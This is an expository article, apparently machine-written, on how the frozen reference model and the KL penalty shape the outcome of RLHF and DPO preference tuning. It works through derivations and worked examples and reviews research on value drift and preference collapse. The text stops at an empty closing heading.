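# Choosing the reference model in preference tuning of language models

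## The reference model and the penalty for leaving it

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect judgments, usually from people, about which of two answers to a prompt is better, and adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. In most versions, they also keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and penalize the model in training to the extent that it favours answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. The choice of which earlier model to freeze matters because no set of judgments covers everything a model might write.

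### From raw text to a reward model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

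Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers continue the same next-token training on prompts paired with good answers, and the resulting SFT model responds like an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods were later used for ChatGPT. Hired contractors wrote the demonstrations.

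*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out two problems with training an SFT model to imitate demonstrations. The training objective treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same sort of error, and it pushes the model to copy bad demonstrations as well as good ones. Training on comparisons avoids some of these problems, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is decent for a task like this but leaves a lot of noise.

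The usual way to handle the noise is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change these percentages.

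To estimate the scores, developers build a reward model. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The purpose of the reward model is to score answers that no person has looked at. The main danger is that it is fitted only to the kinds of answers in the comparisons, so its scores for other kinds may be wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a language model to score well on the reward model.

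### Measuring the distance

The model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$: for each prompt, it is a probability distribution over possible answers. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The common measure of how far the policy has moved is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence),

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

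which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over answers that the policy itself gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, and the reference gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A policy that gives each half the time has a divergence of

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats.}$$

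Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give 0.37, so this isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, although people in the field often call it one. A policy that always gives B, the reference's rare answer, is 2.30 nats away, while a policy that always gives A is only 0.11 nats away. The measure is large when a policy favors answers that are improbable under the reference, but small when a policy stops giving minority answers. If the reference gives an answer probability zero, any policy that ever produces it is infinitely far away.

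The log-ratios of an answer's tokens add up, so small differences per token can become large over a whole answer. A divergence of 10 nats over a 24-token passage is only about 0.4 nats per token, but it means that passages sampled from the policy are typically about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference.

### The objective and its solution

The standard objective is expected reward minus the KL divergence, with a weight β that sets the price of each nat:

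$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts. This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

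$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference according to reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y')/\beta)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ is there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta = \log \pi^* + \log Z$, and substituting this into the quantity to minimise leaves

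$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0 in the two-answer example, the best policy gives B 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, 86% at β = 0.25, and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, staying at the reference scores 0.10, and the 45% policy scores 0.25. Switching entirely to B scores 1 − 0.5 × 2.30, or about −0.15, which is worse than not training. In general, B becomes as likely as A only when its reward advantage is β log 9, about 2.2β. If the two rewards are equal, the policy keeps the reference's nine-to-one split, so the reference works like a second, unstated reward.

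Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. RLHF approaches it by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, the answer receives the adjusted reward $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. The policy may not reach $\pi^*$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already written down the exact solution, and they estimated its score for one artificial reward. After training on two million sampled answers, the number used in their main experiments, their policies still scored well below that estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

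### Direct preference optimization

Four years later Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, reads the exact solution backwards. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry depends only on gaps between scores, so the term cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference through the policy and the reference alone. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

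$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\pi} - m_{\text{ref}})\big)\big], \qquad m_{\pi} = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad m_{\text{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The average is over the recorded pairs. The policy's margin, $m_{\pi}$, is the log-probability it gives the preferred answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The reference margin, $m_{\text{ref}}$, is the same quantity for the reference model. DPO trains the policy to raise its margin above the reference margin, and a policy can do that while still giving the rejected answer more often than the preferred one. In the running example, suppose people prefer B to A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The reference margin is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the policy's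 margin is 2 − 2.2 = −0.2, so the ideal policy gives B only 45% of the time, as before.

DPO weights each training pair in proportion to how wrongly the policy currently orders it, again relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. DPO never measures the KL divergence during training. It uses only the reference's margins on the pairs in the dataset, so its equivalence with the penalised objective applies to the ideal solution, given enough data and a flexible enough policy.

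### Starting point, source of answers, anchor

In the simplest pipeline, a single SFT model provides the starting weights for training, generates the answers that people compare, and, as a frozen copy, anchors the penalty. Writers tend to call it "the initial model" or "the reference" without saying which of these roles they mean. Strictly, the reference is the anchor, because the objective and its solution contain $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but not the starting weights or the source of the compared answers.

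The source of the answers and the starting weights still affect the result. The source of the answers determines where the reward model has evidence, and so where its scores deserve trust. The starting weights would make no difference if training always reached the exact solution, but Ziegler and colleagues found that it can stop well short, and the policy then keeps some of the starting model's behavior. An experiment that swaps one SFT model for another as reference model, source of answers and starting point all at once therefore can't show which swap caused a change in the result.

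Developers can and do use a reference model that didn't write the answers in the preference data. Lambert describes two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preference data came from neither model. A large Qwen model wrote all the preferred answers, and a very small Qwen model wrote all the rejected ones. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. The DPO derivation holds for any pair of answers, whoever wrote them. Even so, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the answers as the reference. When that model is unavailable, they train a stand-in on the preferred answers in the dataset to reduce the mismatch. The stand-in has therefore learned some of the preferences before preference tuning begins.

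### How the penalty came into use

The KL penalty predates preference tuning of large language models. Ziegler and colleagues took it from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music generation (2017) and dialogue (2019). The title of the 2017 paper includes the phrase "conservative fine-tuning". Three OpenAI projects then made the penalty standard. Each used the model from which training started as the reference model, but the kind of starting model differed between projects.

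| Project | Starting point and anchor | Source of the compared answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, a base model; for the style tasks, GPT-2 after further training on books | The same model; in some runs also the current policy |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts | That model, the current policy, the users' summaries and various baselines |
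| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 fine-tuned on contractors' demonstrations | Mostly supervised models, with some from preference-tuned ones |

The reasons for the penalty also changed. In 2019 there were three: it rewards variety in the policy's answers, it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and for the style tasks it was "part of the task definition". People judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the researchers relied on closeness to the reference to keep it coherent and on topic. The policy wrote readable prose with the penalty but produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly" when they removed it. The readable prose came at 10 nats from the reference for cheerfulness and 6 for description. Runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances, so the researchers adjusted β during training to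 hit those targets.

In the same project, a code change accidentally flipped the signs of the reward and the penalty. Training then pushed the policy toward the *lowest*-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit continuations, so the policy learned to write only those, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished. The text stayed fluent throughout because the policy remained close to the reference model, while the reward determined the content.

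Stiennon and colleagues kept two of the reasons, variety and staying near the answers the reward model had seen. They left out the idea that the reference defines part of the task, perhaps because their raters judged whole summaries and not style alone. (The variety argument is weaker than it looks for uncommon answers. In the example above, the penalty for losing the 10% answer completely was only 0.11 nats.) In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, where a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

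Even with the penalty, the tuned models did worse than the original GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The penalty was for moving away from the SFT model, not from GPT-3, so it didn't guarantee that the tuned models would keep GPT-3's abilities. Mixing some ordinary pretraining back in greatly reduced the declines.

As of 2026, according to Lambert, most RLHF still uses a KL penalty towards a reference. The penalty's technical purpose is fairly settled, but besides stabilising training, the reference supplies the behaviour that the model keeps by default. For a policy held near GPT-2, that behaviour comes from people who wrote web pages and books. For one held near the 2020 summariser, it comes from Reddit users, after the researchers had filtered their posts by forum and their summaries by length. For InstructGPT, it comes from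 the demonstrations of about 40 contractors, as imitated by whichever SFT checkpoint scored best on a reward model, so the preference data also influenced the choice of reference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not with human values at large. They were writing about the whole procedure, but the same point applies to the model's default behaviour, which depends on who or what chose the reference and which nobody voted on in any comparison.

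## How the reference decides what feedback leaves open

In the formula for the best policy, $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the odds between any two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

When the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, and the tuned model keeps exactly the reference model's odds. β also drops out, so weakening the penalty doesn't change those odds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) apply this to mathematics problems in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. (Mode collapse means that a model settles on one of several good answers.) Training on these problems usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, so the optimal policy never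 promotes a rare correct solution relative to a common correct one. Better exploration wouldn't help, because this policy is the true optimum of the objective.

### When raters judge only helpfulness

Suppose a user asks whether their city should adopt rent control, and raters are told to judge only how helpful each answer is. Thorough answers get a reward of 1 and thin answers get 0, whichever side they take. Three quarters of the reference model's answers support rent control.

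| Kind of answer | Reward | Reference | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, in favour | 1 | 30% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| Thorough, against | 1 | 10% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Thin, in favour | 0 | 45% | 12.7% | under 0.01% |
| Thin, against | 0 | 15% | 4.2% | under 0.01% |

Training removes most or nearly all of the thin answers, as the raters wanted. In all three columns, 75% of answers favour rent control, although no rater expressed a view on it. The same arithmetic applies to a breezy or formal tone. It applies to refusals only where raters score a refusal and an answer alike, perhaps on a borderline medical question. Elsewhere, raters who care about helpfulness will mark refusals down, and the tuned model will refuse less often than the reference.

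The overall figure doesn't change here because thorough and thin answers lean the same way in the reference. If the thorough answers instead split evenly, 20% and 20%, and the thin ones split 55% to 5%, 75% of the reference's answers would still favour rent control. But after training at β = 0.1 the figure would be 50%, because only the thin answers leaned towards rent control and training removed them. So the result holds only for the odds among answers of equal reward, and a trait's overall frequency can still change if the trait tends to occur with something that raters reward.

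Even if raters are indifferent, the reward model may not score the answers equally. If it scores the answers against rent control 0.1 higher because of some accident in its training data, then at β = 0.1 the odds among thorough answers fall from 3:1 to about 1.1:1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting and calculate that the same gap would then multiply the odds by about $10^{43}$. β has no effect on an exact tie, but it determines how close two rewards must be for the reference to matter.

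The same rule holds for DPO. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the ideal policy's margin exceeds the reference margin by the reward gap divided by β. If raters split evenly on a kind of pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's margin equals the reference margin.

### Changing the reference changes the reward

Suppose a developer replaces reference model A with reference model B and changes nothing else. The effect is identical to keeping A and adding a term to the reward. The proof needs one identity, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma:

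$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, B) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log B(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its answers are, and it doesn't involve the reference at all. Now write $\log B$ as $\log A + \log(B/A)$. The first part joins the entropy to make $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, A)$, and the second part moves into the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, B) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[r + \beta \log \frac{B(y \mid x)}{A(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, A)$$

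The two sides are equal for every policy, not only the best one, as long as A gives nonzero probability to every answer that B might give. Language models normally meet this condition.

If β = 0.1 and an answer is 100 times as likely under B as under A, switching the reference from A to B has the same effect as adding about 0.46 (β × ln 100) to that answer's reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.46 means raters prefer one answer to the other 61% of the time. At β = 0.01 the bonus is only 0.046, which corresponds to a 51% preference. The answer's odds in the ideal policy go up a hundredfold in both cases, but a real preference can outweigh the smaller bonus much more easily.

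Choosing B rather than A as the reference therefore adds $\beta \log(B/A)$ to the reward. Developers write instructions for raters, measure how often the raters agree and test the reward model on held-out comparisons, but none of these steps covers that term. Anyone who has both models can compute it for any answer, but for a single long answer it mostly reflects small differences in wording, added up over hundreds of tokens. Finding out whether B favours a political side or tends to refuse would take many matched answers that differ in that respect and little else.

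GX-Chen and colleagues use the same algebra in the opposite direction. Their method picks one good answer as an anchor, $z$, and gives every other answer above a quality threshold the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The extra term cancels the reference's effect on the relative probabilities of the good answers, so the ideal policy gives them all the same probability. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward, and the reference still determines the relative probabilities of those with equal rewards. Whether equal probabilities are better depends on the trait that varies among the answers. They seem right for different proofs of a theorem, but a developer who wants the reference's tone would lose it.

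### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give this default a Bayesian interpretation. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over possibilities, multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the result to get a posterior distribution. The formula for the best policy has the same form. The reference is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ corresponds to the fit with the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Training is then an attempt to get as close as possible to that posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that the mathematics is older than its use for language models.

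Korbak and colleagues' motivation was that reward alone is a bad target. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. They argue that this would be wrong even with a perfect reward, because a language model should represent a range of possible texts. They also like that the Bayesian view separates specifying the wrong posterior from specifying the right one and failing to reach it. In one of their examples, a rule against curse words, the posterior gives zero probability to any text containing a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same as in the reference.

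We can carry out this inference by sampling. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the posterior, so we first shift the rewards until the highest is zero. We then draw answers from the reference and keep each one with probability $\exp(r/\beta)$. The answers we keep follow the posterior exactly. In the rent-control example at β = 0.5, a hundred draws give 40 thorough answers, all of which we keep, and 60 thin ones, of which we keep about 8. The kept answers are therefore 83% thorough, as in the table.

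The posterior thus describes what the model would have written, given that it passed the filter. The correct prior for this is how often the model writes each answer. Developers usually want to know which answer is good, and that requires a prior for how likely each answer is to be good. Suppose the reference repeats a popular misconception nine times for every time it gives the right answer, and the raters can't tell the difference. The posterior odds are still nine to one for the misconception. These odds are calculated correctly, but they reflect how often people write each answer rather than how likely it is to be good.

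One argument for relying on the frequencies is that human writing contains a great deal of grammar, knowledge and sensible reasoning, so only correcting it is easier for a reward model than judging arbitrary strings of tokens. Ziegler and colleagues got incoherent text without the penalty, which is good evidence for this argument as far as fluency goes. The argument seems much weaker for political lean, where frequency depends on who writes the most. Its strength also depends on the reference, because a model fine-tuned on demonstrations selected for quality comes closer to a record of good answers than a base model does.

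The Bayesian reading also doesn't explain β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, and Bayes' rule has no setting for how much to weight evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives limited guidance on such choices and doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in actual RLHF runs. Their claim that the penalty preserves variety also depends on the penalty's strength. At the settings GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, the posterior itself often puts nearly all its weight on one kind of answer. So the Bayesian reading justifies the form of the objective for someone who already wants to update this reference, but it gives no reason for choosing that reference.

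### Where the default stops holding

The analysis so far describes the ideal policy on a prompt where the penalty applies. Training computes the penalty only on the training prompts, using answers sampled from the policy. A habit that appears in one answer out of 10,000 will hardly ever turn up in those samples, so neither the reward nor the penalty acts on it directly. What happens to the habit depends on the side effects of changes made to the network for other reasons.

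Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the penalty as developers compute it, by clipping extreme log-ratios for stability and then averaging over the sampled answers. Their bounds separate the error due to having few prompts from the error due to having few answers per prompt. For a fixed policy, with rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, log-ratios clipped at 5, and 10,000 prompts with one answer each, the bound on the combined sampling error in the objective is about 0.06 at 95% confidence. Infinitely many answers to each prompt would only reduce it to about 0.03. Clipping adds an error that more data can't remove, because an answer's contribution to the penalty stops changing once its log-ratio passes the threshold.

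Those bounds assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so they don't cover a new language or a subject that the training set left out. Some developers add protection by also training on the initial model's own answers to general prompts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, combined this with a reference penalty when they trained small models on a narrow task, in which several copies of a model pool ratings to choose the best option. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 percentage points. Because they used both safeguards together, we can't tell how much the penalty alone would have preserved.

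Stopping training short of the optimum is a separate problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing average reward itself, which the penalty only opposes. Suppose the policy gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%, so the average reward is 0.8. In the simplest reinforcement learning method, an answer's score inside the network rises in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although the two are equally good. If the reference also favored A over B by 3 to 1, the penalty would eventually restore that ratio, but training may end before that happens.

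Stopping training early can also preserve the starting model's habits, even without a penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. Habits that survive in an experiment may therefore be due as much to the starting weights as to the reference model in the penalty.

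### Behaviour that the reward did not target

Real preference data leaves a lot open. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, and Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Value Drifts* that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets differed mainly in length, tone and manner, and hardly at all in their positions on contested subjects. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models on one of two sets of example conversations, then applied preference tuning and measured the models' stances with 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The two sets of conversations produced different stances. On immigration, one made a small Llama model much more neutral, and the other made it more supportive. Preference tuning mostly left these stances in place.

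Some stances still shifted considerably. On climate change, the average probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 percentage points with PPO, 1 with DPO and 27 with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which seems to understate it for a trait that nobody was trying to train. SimPO produced the largest rise in support on each of the three topics for which they tabulate figures, so the reference may have somewhat limited the shifts under the other methods. But SimPO didn't overturn the earlier stances either, which suggests that much of the stability comes from the data containing so little information about them.

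Something similar seems to happen in much larger models. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the production models. The two versions of each model performed very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns against assuming that other model families behave this way. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reference penalty, since it covers everything after supervised fine-tuning.

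A cleaner test would use feedback that cancels out. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two groups' answers. Depending on the copy, between 0% and 99% of its partisan answers then matched the Democratic majority. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly even mixture, brought every copy near the middle. When the second round was instead DPO on an evenly balanced set, the copies stayed close to where the first round had left them.

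The theory predicts this contrast. Supervised fine-tuning on a 50-50 mixture has its optimum at 50-50, while DPO on pairs that conflict half the time has its optimum at the reference margin, assuming the conflicting pairs cover the same questions. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference is already at that optimum. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reference from that of the starting weights, and reinforcement learning can leave a lean unchanged for another reason. Liu and colleagues also used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. With some starting models, no mixture in the GRPO stage could restore the balance. A likely reason is that the algorithm learns little when nearly every sample picks the same option, because it has little to compare.

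The same project shows that feedback can change a model's answers to questions the feedback never covered. Liu and colleagues kept some survey questions out of training. When they varied the mixture for the other questions, the models' answers to the excluded ones shifted in the same direction, though less strongly.

Evidence from tasks with checkable answers is less consistent. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measures the variety among a small model's correct solutions, which a reward for correctness doesn't take into account. In a pantry-planning task, the variety score was 0.91 before training and 0.931 after training with a penalty at β = 0.3. In the MathIR domain, the same β gave a variety score of only 0.099, and the model found a correct answer within eight attempts just 21% of the time. A rival method that rehearsed correct solutions from earlier in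 training reached 82%, with even less variety. Across the domains, the results depended heavily on β. For the ideal policy, β shouldn't affect the odds among equally correct answers, so these runs probably ended some distance from the optimum.

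## When the reference and human judgments disagree

When raters have no preference between two answers, the tuned model keeps the reference's odds. When they do have one, the tuned model mixes it with the reference's odds, and the result can be a long way from both. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B. In the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is then $\log(p/(1-p))$, and putting this gap into the exact solution gives

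$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this formula for both RLHF and DPO in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference's odds by the raters' odds. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the result should depend only on the raters. They regard the reference's influence as a bias in the method itself, because it remains even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

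### A 70 to 30 split

Take raters who split 70 to 30 in favour of A.

| Reference's share for A | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 37% | 99.92% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 2% | 98% |

Only the even reference (50% preferred answers) at β = 1 reproduces the raters' 70%. With a reference that gives preferred answers 20% of the time, most of the tuned model's answers are still the kind that most raters reject. If the reference already matches the raters, the tuned model ends up at 84%, because training applies their preference a second time.

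Lowering β weakens the reference, but it also raises the raters' odds to a higher power. At β = 0.1, odds of 7 to 3 for A become about 4,800 to 1, so the tuned model almost never gives B, which 30% of raters prefer, whatever the reference was. The value of β therefore sets how large a majority is needed to overturn the reference. If the reference favours B by four to one, A needs 80% of the raters to become as likely as B at β = 1, 53.5% at β = 0.1, and 50.3% at β = 0.01. No single β makes the model choose a 70% majority's preferred answer 70% of the time on every prompt, because the reference's odds differ from prompt to prompt.

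In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually ignores a minority's view. A very lopsided reference can cause this, as in the last row at β = 1, and so can a small β. To see whether real references are that lopsided, they sampled two answers to each prompt and calculated how the reference, either Llama-2-7B or the smaller open model OPT-1.3B, divided its probability between the two. The first answer's share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

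A single pair of texts is weak evidence that the reference model is biased towards one opinion. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, an answer's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length, so two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities even when they make the same point.

Early stopping lessens the bias in some cases, but training still moves toward the wrong target. In the 20% case at β = 1, stopping early would make the result worse, because the policy starts at 20% and would stop before reaching 37%.

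Changing the measure of distance doesn't help either. The KL divergence belongs to a large family, the f-divergences, each of which averages some convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference's answers. Replace the KL penalty with another member of the family, set the derivative of the objective to zero, and the best policy comes out as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

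for every answer that keeps a nonzero probability, where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The choice of $f$ changes how quickly the multiplier grows with reward, but the reference's probability stays in front. Two answers with equal rewards still keep the reference's odds. For most choices of $f$ the multiplier isn't an exponential, so even an evenly split reference at β = 1 would no longer give 70%.

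### Taking the reference out and putting it back

The alternative that Xiao and colleagues propose starts from the result they want, which is a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. Any two answers then have the same odds in the policy as among the raters. They ask what has to be added to the reward to make this policy the best one. If the added term may depend only on the policy's own probability for the answer, it has to be $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The objective becomes

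$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is expected reward plus entropy. The weight on the entropy must be exactly 1, so there is nothing to tune. Mathematically this is the usual objective with β = 1 and a reference that gives every possible string of tokens the same probability.

Most strings of tokens are gibberish. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which makes about $10^{47}$ strings of just ten tokens. The entropy term favors a policy that spreads its probability over all of them. To prevent that, the reward model would have to score gibberish many tens of points below sensible answers, although a gap of 5 already means that raters pick the better answer more than 99% of the time. Nobody trained the reward model on random strings, so there is no reason to expect it to score them that low.

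In the experiments, the OPT model's perplexity rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so this model's output was close to random. Llama-2-7B degraded much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48, though one of its sample outputs degenerated into the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times.

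So Xiao and colleagues brought the reference back in a smaller role. Where the reference gives text a probability above a threshold, they treat the text as meaningful and apply only the entropy term. Below the threshold, they apply the ordinary KL penalty. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Hardly any long answer has a probability that high, so in practice the test presumably works on single tokens. Their proof that the method matches human preferences, however, is about whole answers.

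They measured success by the mismatch between the tuned model's odds for two sampled answers and the reward model's odds for the same answers. The mismatch fell in every setting they tried. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, while the best result at β = 0.1 was a smaller fall, from 1.53 to 1.33. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 at β = 0.1.

It is less clear that the models came to represent opinion better. In the Llama comparison, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. If most answers are about the same length, their probabilities differ less, which alone could lower the measured mismatch. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method that adds an entropy bonus. The mismatch was also measured against a reward model instead of people's judgments.

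Even with the threshold, the reference also affects which opinions the tuned model expresses. A view that the reference rarely produces can fall below the threshold, and the KL penalty then applies as before. The experiment with no reference suggests that developers can't just drop the reference. They need some way to separate meaningful text from gibberish, and a language model is the obvious choice.

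### Whether a model should mirror the spread of opinion

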